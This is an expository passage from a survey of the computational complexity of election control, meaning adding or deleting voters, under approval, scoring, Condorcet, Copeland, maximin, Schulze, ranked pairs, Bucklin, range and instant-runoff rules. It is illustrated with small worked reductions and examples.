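Log-APX is the class of optimisation problems for which a polynomial-time method always comes within a factor of the optimum proportional to the logarithm of the input size. The greedy method puts the smallest-plan versions of CCAV and CCDV in this class. The exact-cover proof shows that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can always tell whether a budget of k is enough when k may grow with the size of the election. It does not rule out a fast method that uses at most one voter more than necessary, so Bui and colleagues needed a different reduction to show that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

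This proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given list so that every element is in at least one of them. The sets may have any size and may overlap. Each element again becomes a rival, and each set becomes an unregistered voter, but this time the voter approves of p and every rival outside the set. There are no registered voters, so all the candidates start with zero approvals.

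p gets one approval from each of these voters that the chair adds. A rival gets fewer approvals than p exactly when at least one added voter does not approve of that rival, meaning that the voter's set contains the rival's element. So p is the sole winner exactly when the chosen sets cover every element. With the five triples used earlier, voter 1 would now approve of p and of d through i, and adding voters 1, 3 and 5 would again give p three approvals and each rival two.

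Every successful plan matches a set cover of the same size. A fast method that always found a plan within twice the minimum size would therefore find a cover within twice the minimum, and the same is true of any other ratio. For CCDV, Bui and colleagues represent each set by a registered voter who approves only of the set's members, then add supporters of p so that all the candidates tie. For p to win, every rival must lose at least one approval, so the deleted voters again form a cover.

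*Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proved that approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n, where n is the number of elements, is NP-hard for every ε greater than zero. Earlier limits were weaker. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), a 1998 theorem by Raz led to a proof that ruled out only ratios below a quarter of log n. That proof also relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that some problems in NP take distinctly longer than polynomial time.

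The 2013 limit also applies to approval voting because the elements become rivals. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method for either problem can guarantee a ratio of, say, 0.99 ln r for every number of rivals r. The greedy method guarantees a ratio of at most 1 + ln r, so very little improvement is possible.

Bui and colleagues state their result as Log-APX-completeness. A problem is Log-APX-complete if it is in Log-APX and every other problem in the class reduces to it in a way that preserves the quality of approximate solutions. This is the counterpart of NP-completeness for these optimisation problems. Set cover was already known to be Log-APX-complete, so the two reductions show that CCAV and CCDV under approval voting are too.

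### Ten candidates or a thousand

For a campaign, the guarantee limits how much the greedy method can overspend. The table assumes the worst case, in which every rival starts level with p or ahead:

| Candidates | Rivals to overtake | Guaranteed ratio | Most voters added if 1,000 would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.83 | 2,828 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 7.48 | 7,484 |

Multiplying the number of candidates by 100 makes the guarantee less than three times as loose. But a campaign that can afford 1,000 lifts to the polls may be unable to afford 2,828, so the guarantee may be of little use to a chair with a tight budget.

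The guaranteed ratio depends on how many rivals are level with p or ahead, not on the total number of candidates. With three such rivals, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. With only one, it is 1, so the greedy method finds a smallest plan.

The chair can also use the guarantee to answer the original yes-or-no question in some cases. Suppose there are ten candidates and the budget is 1,000 voters. If the greedy plan uses 1,000 voters or fewer, the chair has a plan that works. If it uses more than 2,828, no plan fits the budget, because the greedy method would otherwise have found a plan with at most 2,828 voters. A result from 1,001 to 2,828 leaves the question open.

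The lower limit, however, does not apply to an election with ten candidates, because it concerns methods that must work for any number of candidates. With ten candidates, absent voters who approve of p can cast at most 512 different ballots, one for each possible selection from the nine rivals. The chair only has to decide how many voters with each ballot to add, which gives an integer program with at most 512 variables and nine constraints. Bredereck and colleagues note that commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi can handle integer programs with thousands of variables and constraints. A campaign could therefore reasonably expect to find the smallest plan, rather than an approximation.

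## Which point-scoring rules are easy to control, and which are hard?

In the proof that adding voters is hard under approval voting, every absent voter approves of exactly four candidates, p and three rivals. These ballots are also valid under 4-approval, and CCAV is NP-complete under that rule too. Under 3-approval, a voter who supports p can support only two rivals, and the chair can find in polynomial time a smallest set of voters to add. *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2014) locates the boundary between easy and hard for a broad family of rules that includes plurality, veto, k-approval and Borda.

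### One list of points for each number of candidates

A scoring vector lists the points a candidate gets for each place on a ballot, from first to last, and no place gets more points than the one before it. With four candidates, plurality has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), veto has (1, 1, 1, 0) and Borda has (3, 2, 1, 0).

A scoring rule needs one vector of scores for each number of candidates, so it could use Borda for even numbers and plurality for odd ones. Pure scoring rules, which Betzler and Dorn introduced in 2010, exclude such mixtures. Under a pure rule, adding a candidate always inserts one score into the vector and leaves the others unchanged. Plurality inserts another 0, veto inserts another 1, and Borda inserts a new highest score at the front. The rule used for Nauru's parliament, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, is also pure.

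Adding the same number to every entry of a vector, or multiplying every entry by the same positive number, never changes the winner, so (2, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −1) define the same rule.

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved that CCAV is in P for these pure scoring rules:

- k-approval with k at most 3
- k-veto with k at most 2
- (a, b, 0, …, 0), where only the top two places can earn points
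- (2, 1, …, 1, 0), where one place is best, one is worst and all the others are equal

CCAV is NP-complete for every other pure scoring rule, including Borda, the Nauru rule and the rule under which each voter approves of the top half of the candidates. These results assume that p only has to tie for first (the nonunique-winner model) and that elections can have any number of candidates.

### Voters as lines between candidates

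The methods for k-approval and k-veto come from *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (Lin, 2010). Suppose the rule is 3-approval and the chair may add up to k voters. Adding a voter who approves of p never lets a rival gain on p, so the chair can add k of p's supporters, or all of them if there are fewer than k. If p starts with s(p) points and the chair adds k supporters, p finishes with s(p) + k. A rival c who starts with s(c) points can then receive at most s(p) + k − s(c) more approvals without overtaking p.

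Each useful voter approves of p and two rivals. Lin draws the rivals as points and each useful voter as a line joining the two rivals that voter approves of. The chair has to choose k lines without exceeding the number allowed at any point.

Suppose p has 10 points, the rivals a, b, c and d have 11 each, and the chair may add two voters. Three absent voters approve of p. The first also approves of a and b, the second of b and c, and the third of c and d. Adding any two of them brings p to 12, so each rival can gain at most one point without overtaking p. If the chair starts with the second voter, b and c reach 12, and adding either of the other voters would put one of them on 13. Adding the first and third voters instead leaves all five candidates tied on 12.

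This is a matching problem, and matching algorithms get past such dead ends by swapping chosen lines for unchosen ones. Starting with only the line from b to c, the algorithm finds the path a–b–c–d, whose lines are unchosen, chosen and unchosen. Reversing all three choices leaves two chosen lines instead of one. If no path of this kind exists, the matching is already as large as possible. Related methods also handle larger allowances and voters with identical ballots in polynomial time.

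Under 2-veto, the chair adds only voters who do not veto p, so p's veto count stays the same. Any rival with fewer vetoes than p must gain enough to match it. Each added voter vetoes two rivals and is again a line between them, but now each point needs at least a certain number of lines, and the chair wants to use as few as possible. This is an edge-covering problem, which matching also solves. If every rival needs one veto, for example, the chair finds a largest matching and then adds one line for each point that the matching misses.

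### When first place is worth more than second

Under (3, 2, 0, …, 0), a useful voter ranks p and one rival in the top two places, in either order, so the ballot gives points to only one rival. If all the useful voters ranked p in the same place, the chair could calculate p's final score, work out how many more ballots could give each rival points with p still winning, and add voters one at a time. The hard part is choosing how many voters to add who rank p first and how many who rank p second.

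Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor show that the chair can ignore most mixtures. Two voters who rank p first and different rivals second give p 6 points and each of those rivals 2, so p gains at least 4 points on everyone. Two voters who rank p second give p only 4 points, so p gains at most 4 on anyone. The first pair is therefore at least as good as the second.

The chair needs to check only two kinds of plan. One kind adds at most one voter who ranks p second. In the other, all the unused voters who rank p first have the same second choice. Each kind has few enough starting points that the chair can try them all, completing each one greedily. For other values of a and b with a greater than b, the same argument works with groups of ℓ voters instead of pairs, where ℓ(a − b) is at least b.

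### Moving points from one rival to another

The fourth easy case, (2, 1, …, 1, 0), requires a different method. The chair never adds a voter who ranks p last, and begins with those who rank p first, because each of them lets p gain on every rival. If the limit on added voters is too low to include them all, the chair repeatedly adds one whose last-ranked candidate currently has the most points.

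All the remaining useful voters rank p in the middle. Each gives 2 points to their first-placed candidate, none to their last-placed candidate, and 1 to everyone else. Compared with giving every candidate 1 point, this moves one point from the last-placed candidate to the first-placed one.

Suppose p now has 20 points, a has 23, b has 20 and c has 17, and these voters are still absent:

| Number of voters | First place | Last place | Effect |
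|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a | Moves a point from a to c |
| 2 | b | a | Moves a point from a to b |
| 2 | c | b | Moves a point from b to c |

Candidate a has three points too many, and only c has room for them. One point can go directly from a to c, but the other two have to pass through b, which takes two voters per point. The chair therefore needs all five voters, whose votes leave the four candidates tied on 25. A voter who ranks b first and a last would be useless alone, because b would overtake p.

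In general, the chair solves a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the lowest-cost way to send a given amount through a network of pipes. Here a source supplies a, b and c with their current 23, 20 and 17 points, and a drain accepts at most 20 points from each. Each row of the table is a pipe between two rivals, with a capacity equal to the number of voters in the row and a cost of one voter per point. The chair succeeds exactly when all 60 points can reach the drain within the remaining budget.

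Polynomial-time algorithms can find a minimum-cost flow. Because all the capacities are whole numbers, at least one such flow never splits a point, so the chair can turn that flow into a list of voters.

### Why three points for first place make the problem hard

CCAV is NP-complete for the rule (3, 1, …, 1, 0), even though this rule orders the places in the same way as (2, 1, …, 1, 0). Subtracting 1 from every entry gives (2, 0, …, 0, −1). A ballot then gives its first-placed candidate two points but takes only one from its last-placed candidate, so it no longer just moves a point from one to the other.

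The proof starts from three-dimensional matching, an NP-complete problem. In one example, there are k teachers, k classes and k rooms, with a list of permitted combinations of one teacher, one class and one room. The task is to choose k combinations that use every teacher, class and room exactly once.

In the election, every teacher, class, room and combination is a rival of p. The registered voters put each class 1 point ahead of p, each teacher and room 2 points behind, and each combination level with p. For each combination S, there are three absent voters, all of whom rank p in the middle:

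- One ranks S first and its class last.
- One ranks its teacher first and S last.
- One ranks its room first and S last.

The chair may add 3k voters. Every class has to lose a point, so it must come last on some added ballot. That ballot puts a combination S 2 points ahead of p, and S loses this lead only if it comes last on two other added ballots. The chair must therefore add both of the other voters for S, which brings its teacher and its room level with p. No teacher or room can gain 2 points twice without overtaking p. The chair can add only three voters per class, so it can succeed exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

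Under (2, 1, …, 1, 0), S would be only 1 point ahead and need only one last place. The votes the chair chooses would form a chain from the class to S and then to one other candidate, as in the flow problem. With 3 points for first place, the chain has to branch, which ties the teacher and the room to the same choice.

The rule (3, 2, …, 2, 0) is equivalent to (1, 0, …, 0, −2), so one last place cancels two first places, which reverses the direction of the branching. More generally, if the middle places earn b points and last place earns none, CCAV is NP-complete unless first place earns exactly b or 2b. The rule (2, 1, …, 1, 0) is the only easy case that depends on the point values as well as the order of the places.

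### Ballots that encode triples

Many other rules are hard to control because one ballot can single out three rivals. In a 3-veto version of the earlier puzzle, the nine elements a to i become rivals of p, and each of five absent voters vetoes the three rivals in one of the triples abc, cde, def, fgh and ghi. One registered voter vetoes p and two dummy candidates, included only to fill places on the ballot.

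Candidate p has one veto and the nine rivals have none, so each rival needs at least one. If the chair may add three voters, they cast nine vetoes in total, so each rival must get exactly one. The chair therefore has to find the three triples that do not overlap (abc, def and ghi).

Under 4-approval, the preferred candidate p takes one of the top four places on a ballot, and a triple of rivals fills the other three. With more than four approvals or more than three vetoes, dummy candidates can fill the extra places. Matching algorithms solve the problem when each useful ballot links two rivals, but no polynomial-time method is known when each links three.

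Under rules such as Borda, points fall gradually from first place to last. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved that CCAV is NP-complete for a pure rule if, for some number of candidates, fourth place earns more points than third from last. Borda meets this condition with seven candidates, where fourth place earns 3 points and third from last earns 2.

If fourth place is worth more than the middle of the ballot, the top four places can work like 4-approval. Otherwise, the middle is worth more than third from last, and the bottom three places can work like 3-veto. In the 3-veto version, each absent voter ranks p first and gives every rival a fixed place, except that the three members of one triple move to the bottom three places and dummies take their usual ones. The starting scores ensure that a rival overtakes p unless at least one of the k added ballots puts that rival in the bottom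 three.

The proof needs registered voters whose ballots produce these starting scores. It starts with any ranking and all its rotations, each of which moves the last candidate to the top and the others down one place. All the candidates tie because each occupies every place once. Swapping two candidates on one of these ballots then transfers the difference in points between their places from one to the other. Repeated swaps with a dummy candidate create the required gaps in score.

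The remaining rules have equal scores from fourth place to third from last, and each type needs its own proof. One example is (2, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), which differs from 3-approval only in giving an extra point for first place. For each combination in the teachers' puzzle, this proof uses two rivals, S and S′, and four absent voters who all rank p second:

| First place | Third place |
|---|---|
| Teacher | S |
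| Class | S |
| Room | S′ |
| S | S′ |

The starting scores let S gain at most 2 points and S′ at most 1. S can therefore come first once or third twice, but not first and third, which would earn 3 points. S′ can come third only once. For each combination, the chair can add either the first three ballots, which selects it, or the fourth, which rejects it. With n combinations, p needs n + 2k added voters to catch up, which the chair can reach only by selecting k combinations and rejecting the rest. Each teacher, class and room can come first only once, so the selected combinations solve the puzzle. Under 3-approval, first and third place are worth the same, so S could take one of each and the switch would fail.

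### Why deletion has different limits

Deleting a 3-approval ballot for a, b and c lowers each of their scores by one point relative to everyone else's. Adding a ballot that vetoes a, b and c has the same effect under 3-veto. Deleting voters under 3-approval is therefore similar to adding voters under 3-veto, which is hard. Likewise, deleting voters under 3-veto is similar to adding voters under 3-approval, which is easy.

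A chair who adds voters under 3-approval chooses ballots that include p, which leaves only two places for rivals. A chair who deletes voters chooses ballots that leave p out, so all three approvals go to rivals. The useful ballots are pairs when the chair adds voters and triples when the chair deletes them. Lin found these limits:

| Rule | CCAV is in P | CCAV is NP-complete | CCDV is in P | CCDV is NP-complete |
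|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-approval | k at most 3 | k at least 4 | k at most 2 | k at least 3 |
| k-veto | k at most 2 | k at least 3 | k at most 3 | k at least 4 |

The deletion proof for approval voting works under 3-approval with small changes, because each triple voter already approves of exactly three rivals. Two added voters each approve of p and two dummies. Other added voters each approve of one rival and two dummies, and there are enough of them to bring every rival up to three approvals. Deleting any of these added voters takes an approval from at most one rival, so a chair who may delete three voters still has to find three triples that do not overlap.

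In *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016) extended the classification of CCDV to all pure scoring rules. They defined the dual of a rule by reversing its vector and changing the sign of every entry. CCDV under a rule has the same complexity as CCAV under its dual. CCDV is therefore in P for 1- and 2-approval, for 1-, 2- and 3-veto, for rules that distinguish only the bottom two places, and for (2, 1, …, 1, 0), which is its own dual. It is NP-complete for every other pure scoring rule.

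The rule (2, 1, 0, …, 0) is easy to control by adding voters but hard to control by deleting them. Adding a voter who supports p, the candidate the chair wants to win, gives points to at most one rival, whereas deleting a voter can take 2 points from one rival and 1 from another.

A fast method for adding voters translates directly into a fast method for deleting them under the dual rule, but a hardness proof does not. A chair who adds voters cannot remove the registered voters whose ballots set up the hard problem, while a chair who deletes voters can. In the 3-approval example, deleting those ballots helps the chair too little to matter, but proofs for other rules need stronger safeguards against such deletions.

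Under (1, 0, …, 0, −2), for example, suppose the proof needs a ballot that ranks some rival first and a dummy d₁ last, and d₁ is tied with p. If the chair deletes that ballot, d₁ gains 2 points and passes p, so the chair has to delete two ballots that rank d₁ first. Those ballots rank another dummy, d₂, last, so d₂ gains 4 points and the chair has to delete four more. The number of deletions doubles at each step and totals 1,023 after ten steps, so a short chain of dummies is enough to exceed the budget.

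Hemaspaandra and Schnoor conjecture that, for some pure scoring rules, the manipulation problem is of intermediate difficulty, neither in P nor NP-complete.

Matching also helps a chair who has to replace voters one for one, as in a parliament with a fixed number of seats. *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2023) gives an example under 2-approval with five registered voters. Two approve of p and b, two of a and b, and one of b and c, so b leads p by five points to two. Of the four unregistered voters, two approve of a and c, one of b and c, and one of p and a.

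If the chair may replace three voters, it can keep the two who support p and add the voter for p and a, plus both voters for a and c. Candidates p and a then tie on three points, ahead of b and c on two. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra represent both registered and unregistered voters as lines, and give weight only to the registered ones. A matching with the greatest weight keeps as many of the original voters as possible, so it shows whether the allowed number of replacements is enough. If voters themselves have different weights, even adding them under 2-approval is NP-complete.

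### Borda

Under Borda, deleting a ballot has the same effect on the gaps between candidates as adding the reverse ballot. Borda is therefore its own dual, and CCAV and CCDV are both NP-complete. Russell's 2007 master's thesis, *Complexity of control of Borda count elections*, showed that CCAV is hard and was apparently the first study of control under this rule. *Control in Computational Social Choice* credits the CCDV result to Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's 2016 classification.

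The same survey credits Russell with showing that both destructive problems are easy. The chair can again consider one rival at a time, but under Borda some ballots help that rival more than others. To stop c by adding voters, the chair picks a rival i, sorts the absent voters by how many more points they give i than c, and adds those with the largest differences first. To stop c by deleting voters, the chair removes first those who favour c over i by the most points.

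In the seven-member society's election, a leads b 13 points to 12. Voter 1 ranks a first and b last, so deleting that ballot takes three points from a and none from b, and b wins 12 to 10. The same sorting method works for every scoring rule whose points are quick to compute.

The constructive problems remain NP-hard even when all the voters' preferences fit the same left-to-right order of the candidates, as Yang proved in *On the Complexity of Borda Control in Single-Peaked Elections*.

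Voters may also rank only their favourites and leave the rest of the ballot blank. Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, consider three ways of scoring such ballots. They state that CCAV and CCDV are NP-hard if voters may rank three or more candidates, and in P if they may rank at most two.

For deletion, the second claim conflicts with Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's theorem. When a voter ranks two candidates, one of the three scoring methods gives 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and 0 to everyone else. If every voter ranks exactly two candidates, this method is the rule (2, 1, 0, …, 0), for which CCDV is NP-complete by that theorem.

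## How hard is it under Condorcet, Copeland, Schulze and other ranked rules?

Under scoring rules, a chair can judge a ballot by the points it gives p and each rival. Condorcet and several other rules instead compare candidates in pairs. With ten candidates, p is in nine head-to-head contests, and adding or deleting one ballot changes p's margin in all nine. A voter who ranks p fourth helps p against six rivals and hurts p against three.

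### Condorcet: finding any plan at all

Bui and colleagues adapted Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's 1992 hardness proof for CCAV so that it works even if the chair may add any number of voters. The triples abc, cde, def, fgh and ghi from the approval proof illustrate the change.

The candidates are p, z and the nine elements a to i. Two registered voters rank the nine elements first, then p, then z. Two others rank p first, then z, then the elements. So p ties with every element at two votes each and beats z four to none. Each triple has one absent voter, who ranks its three elements first, then z, then p, then the other six elements.

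Every absent voter prefers z to p, so p stays ahead of z only if the chair adds at most three of them. If the chair adds only one or two, the elements in their triples at least tie with p, so the chair must add exactly three. An element in one of the three triples then loses to p by four votes to three, but an element in two of them beats p by the same score. Adding voters 1, 3 and 5, whose triples do not overlap, lets p beat all ten rivals by four votes to three. The chair can therefore make p the Condorcet winner exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

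Since z limits the size of the plan, the proof needs no budget. Unless P equals NP, this rules out polynomial-time approximation within any factor under Condorcet. A method that guaranteed a plan at most a million times the size of the smallest would still have to find a plan whenever one exists, and would therefore solve the puzzle.

Bui and colleagues prove the same for deleting voters, a result they describe as surprising. With no limit on deletions, the obvious plan is to remove everyone who does not support p. This works under plurality and approval. It also works under Condorcet if at least one voter ranks p first, so their proof uses an election in which no voter ranks p first.

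They start from Hitting Set, another NP-complete puzzle. In a small case, the task is to pick at most two of four people so that each of three committees has at least one member among those picked. Committee K consists of persons 1 and 2, L of persons 2 and 3, and M of persons 3 and 4. The election has eight candidates and seven voters:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Core 1 | K, L, M, d₂, d₃, p, d₁, e |
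| Core 2 | d₁, d₃, p, d₂, e, K, L, M |
| Core 3 | d₁, d₂, p, d₃, e, K, L, M |
| Person 1 | L, M, e, p, d₁, d₂, d₃, K |
| Person 2 | M, e, p, d₁, d₂, d₃, K, L |
| Person 3 | K, e, p, d₁, d₂, d₃, L, M |
| Person 4 | K, L, e, p, d₁, d₂, d₃, M |

The chair cannot delete a core voter. Without core 1, for example, no remaining voter prefers p to both d₁ and e, so p cannot have a majority against both. The three core voters prefer p to e and the four person voters prefer e to p, so at most two person voters can stay. But p trails each of d₁, d₂ and d₃ by two votes to one among the core voters, so at least two person voters have to stay. So the chair must delete exactly two person voters.

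Among the core voters, p leads each committee by two votes to one. Each remaining person voter prefers p only to the committees that person belongs to. With two person voters remaining, p beats a committee if at least one of them belongs to it, and otherwise loses to it by three votes to two. Keeping persons 2 and 3 works, but keeping persons 1 and 2 fails because neither belongs to committee M.

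### Rules that always elect someone

Under Condorcet, one tie is enough to stop a candidate from winning. Several other rules elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, but still choose a winner if there isn't. Under these rules, the chair can stop the leader only by raising a rival to the leader's level, and the rival's standing depends on more than its contest with the leader.

Copeland voting gives a candidate one point for each contest won and α points for each contest tied, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1, usually one half. Ramon Llull, a Catalan mystic, proposed the version with α = 1 in the thirteenth century for choosing abbots and bishops. A football league that awards three points for a win and one for a draw corresponds to α = 1/3.

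Maximin scores each candidate by the number of votes it receives in its worst contest.

The Schulze rule also uses indirect victories. If x beats y and y beats z, there is a chain from x to z, whose strength is its smallest margin of victory. A candidate wins if, for every rival, its strongest chain to the rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. The Wikimedia Foundation and the Debian software project have used this rule.

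Ranked pairs goes through the contests from the largest margin to the smallest. It fixes the winner of each contest above the loser, unless this contradicts what it has already fixed, and elects the candidate at the top of the finished ranking.

In the seven-member society's election, b beats a by a margin of 3, a beats c by 3, and c beats b by 1. The two absent members rank the candidates a, d, c, b. Adding them changes the result under all four rules:

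| Rule | Seven voters | Nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | a and b tie on 2 points | a and d tie on 2 points |
| Maximin | b, with 3 votes in its worst contest | a, with 4 |
| Schulze | b | a |
| Ranked pairs | b | a |

With nine voters, b still beats a head to head, by 5 votes to 4. But a now beats c by a margin of 5 and c beats b by a margin of 3, so a's chain to b has strength 3, while b's only chain to a has strength 1. So a overtakes b under Schulze, partly because of ballots that strengthen c.

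### Copeland and maximin

All four voter problems are NP-hard under Copeland for every rational α from 0 to 1 (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008, *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*). All four are also NP-hard under maximin (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010, *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*).

An election with the familiar triples shows why even destructive control is hard under maximin. Suppose 100 people are registered, and the chair wants to stop w from winning. Head to head, w and a rival r tie at 50 votes each. Each of the nine elements a to i beats r by 51 to 49 and loses to w by 46 to 54. The maximin scores are therefore 50 for w, 49 for r and 46 for each element.

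Each of the five absent voters ranks the six elements outside one triple first, then r, then the three elements in the triple, and w last. Adding these voters never raises w's score. It raises r's score to 50 only if the chosen triples together contain every element, because r needs another vote in each of the nine contests. No element can reach w's score, because three added voters bring the elements' scores to 49 at most. With a budget of three, the chair can therefore stop w from winning alone only by adding the voters for abc, def and ghi. The same election shows that constructive control, where the chair wants r to win or tie, is hard.

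An election with these margins can be built using a method that McGarvey published in 1953. The method adds two ballots at a time. The first ranks x first, y second and the remaining candidates in some order. The second ranks the remaining candidates in reverse order, then x, then y. Together they raise x's margin over y by two and leave every other margin unchanged. Repeating this with different pairs can produce any required set of even margins.

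### Schulze: every detour counts

Parkes and Xia (2012), in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze’s Rule and Ranked Pairs*, proved that all four voter problems are NP-hard under Schulze. For destructive control by adding voters, their construction with nine elements starts from these margins:

- p beats w by 6.
- w beats each element by 18.
- Each element beats p by 10.
- The elements all tie with one another.

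The chair wants to keep w from winning, and only p can catch up. At the start, w has a chain of strength 10 to p through each of the nine elements, while p's chain to w has strength 6. Each absent voter ranks a triple first, then p, then w, then the other six elements. Each added voter raises p's margin over w by 1. It also raises the margin of each element in the triple over p by 1 and lowers the margin of each of the other six elements over p by 1.

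| Voters added | p's chain to w | w's strongest chain to p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 |
| 1, 3 and 5 (abc, def, ghi) | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2 and 4 (abc, cde, fgh) | 9 | 11, through c |

With a budget of three added voters, p ties with w only if the three triples do not overlap, because any element in two of them gives w a chain of strength 11. Adding fewer than three voters also fails because it leaves p's chain too weak.

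Under plurality, Condorcet or approval, the chair can measure w's lead over one rival and count the voters who would reduce it. Here every absent voter improves p's direct result against w by the same amount, so the chair can't use that count to tell a good plan from a bad one. The chair also has to control nine indirect paths through other candidates, and each added ballot strengthens three of them. Trying one rival at a time no longer helps, because raising even one rival is as hard as the puzzle.

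The constructive proof needs one change, which is to start p with a margin of 8 over w instead of 6. Three voters with separate triples then bring p's chain to 11 against 9, and p becomes the only winner. With any other plan, p at best ties.

For deletion, each triple becomes a registered voter who ranks w first, then the six elements outside the triple, then p, then the triple. Deleting this ballot changes p's margins just as adding one of the earlier ballots does. Parkes and Xia place p in roughly the top half of each of the other ballots, so that deleting those cannot help p enough. A theorem in their paper settles destructive control by deleting votes for Schulze, although the introduction lists it as an open question.

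Menton and Singh's 2013 proof that constructive control by deleting candidates is hard under Schulze contained an error. The proof translated logical formulas into elections, but *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-clause formula that has a solution even though the chair has no successful plan in the corresponding election. The paper repairs the proof by changing the numbers of ballots. The results on control by adding or deleting voters do not depend on this proof, because they come from separate constructions by Parkes and Xia. The 2024 paper also proves that control by replacing voters one for one is NP-complete under both Schulze and ranked pairs, whether the chair wants to help a candidate or stop one.

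### Ranked pairs

CCAV and DCAV are also hard under ranked pairs, and the proof uses the election in which p starts 8 ahead of w. The rule first fixes w above the nine elements, because those margins are the largest. After the chair adds voters 1, 3 and 5, the next largest margin is p's 11 over w, so the rule fixes p above w. The elements' victories over p contradict the order already fixed, so the rule ignores them and elects p.

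If two of the triples overlap, an element in both also beats p by 11. Parkes and Xia use a tie-breaking order that considers this contest before the one between p and w. The rule then fixes the element above p, which already puts w above p, so w wins. Since p wins whenever w does not, the same election works for both aims. Parkes and Xia state that the proof extends to other tie-breaking orders, and prove both deletion problems hard in a similar way.

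The fixed order also affects how hard it is to find the winners. In the version of ranked pairs that Tideman originally proposed, a candidate wins if any way of breaking the ties elects that candidate. Brill and Fischer (2012) proved in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* that deciding whether a candidate wins under this version is NP-complete. Constructive control that allows ties is therefore at least as hard, because a chair with a budget of zero succeeds exactly when p already wins.

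### Bucklin, fallback and range voting

Bucklin voting counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on, until some candidate has support from more than half the voters. If several candidates do so at the same step, the one with the most support wins. In the society's election, no candidate has the four first places needed for a majority. When the top two places are counted, candidate a has five supporters and candidate b has four, so a wins.

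Fallback voting combines Bucklin with approval voting. Each voter ranks only the candidates they approve of, and the votes are counted as in Bucklin. If no candidate reaches a majority, the one with the most approvals wins.

*Control in Computational Social Choice* credits the analysis of both rules to Erdélyi, Fellows, Rothe and Schend (2015). CCAV and CCDV are NP-complete under both, while DCAV and DCDV are in P. For fallback, the NP-hardness results follow from those for approval voting. If the election includes many registered voters who each approve only of their own dummy candidate, no candidate can reach a majority, so fallback elects the approval winner.

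Destructive control is easy under Bucklin because the chair can examine one rival and one stage of the count at a time. To stop candidate w, some rival must have a majority by stage i and at least as much support as w, and w must not have had a majority one stage earlier. All that matters about a voter is whether they rank w above, at or below place i and whether they rank the rival in the top i places, so there are at most six kinds of voter. The chair can try every combination of how many voters of each kind to add or delete, since the number of combinations is polynomial.

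In range voting, each voter gives every candidate a score, such as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Normalised range voting first stretches each ballot so that the voter's favourite gets the maximum and the least-liked candidate gets zero. Menton studied both rules in 2013. The constructive voter problems are NP-complete under both, because a voter who uses only the lowest and highest scores in effect casts an approval ballot. The destructive problems are in P, by the same sorting method as under Borda. The method still works with normalisation because adding or deleting voters leaves the candidates unchanged, so the chair can normalise every ballot once at the start.

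### Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots on to the next remaining candidate. It is the single-winner form of the single transferable vote (STV). Adding voters can have strange effects under this rule. Suppose 100 people vote as follows:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | p, b, a |
| 31 | b, p, a |
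| 29 | a, b, p |

The rule eliminates a, whose supporters move to b, and b beats p by 60 votes to 40. If the chair adds three voters who rank the candidates a, b, p, then a has 32 first places and b has 31, so the rule eliminates b instead. All of b's supporters move to p, who beats a by 71 votes to 32, even though the added voters rank p last. A chair who supports p therefore cannot begin by discarding the absent voters who dislike p, as a chair can under approval voting.

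Such examples do not prove that the chair's problem is NP-hard. Parkes and Xia conjecture that STV broadly resists the kinds of control they study, which include all four voter problems. *Control in Computational Social Choice* does not list instant-runoff among the rules with known control results. Finding the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter an instant-runoff result is NP-complete, but that is a bribery problem.

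Under STV, CCAV and CCDV are NP-hard even with a budget of zero if the chair succeeds whenever some tie-breaking order makes the preferred candidate win. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) notes that deciding whether such an order exists is NP-hard. This argument does not apply when the order is fixed, because the winner can then be found in polynomial time.

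### Control above NP

Under most of the rules so far, control is in NP because counting the ballots is fast. Three older proposals are different, because working out who has won is itself too hard:

- Dodgson's rule is Lewis Carroll's method of counting swaps on the ballots.
- Young's rule elects the candidate who could beat or tie with every rival after the fewest deletions of voters.
- Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking that disagrees with the voters as little as possible, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders two candidates the other way. The candidate at the top of such a ranking wins.

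In the society's election, b loses only to c, by 4 votes to 3, so deleting one voter who prefers c to b leaves b unbeaten, which is enough under Young's rule. Candidate a loses to b by 5 to 2 and needs three deletions, and c and d need at least three each, so b wins. Computing a candidate's score under Young's rule therefore means solving a form of control by deleting voters. A chair who deletes voters to change the winner has to change these scores, each of which is itself the answer to a deletion problem.

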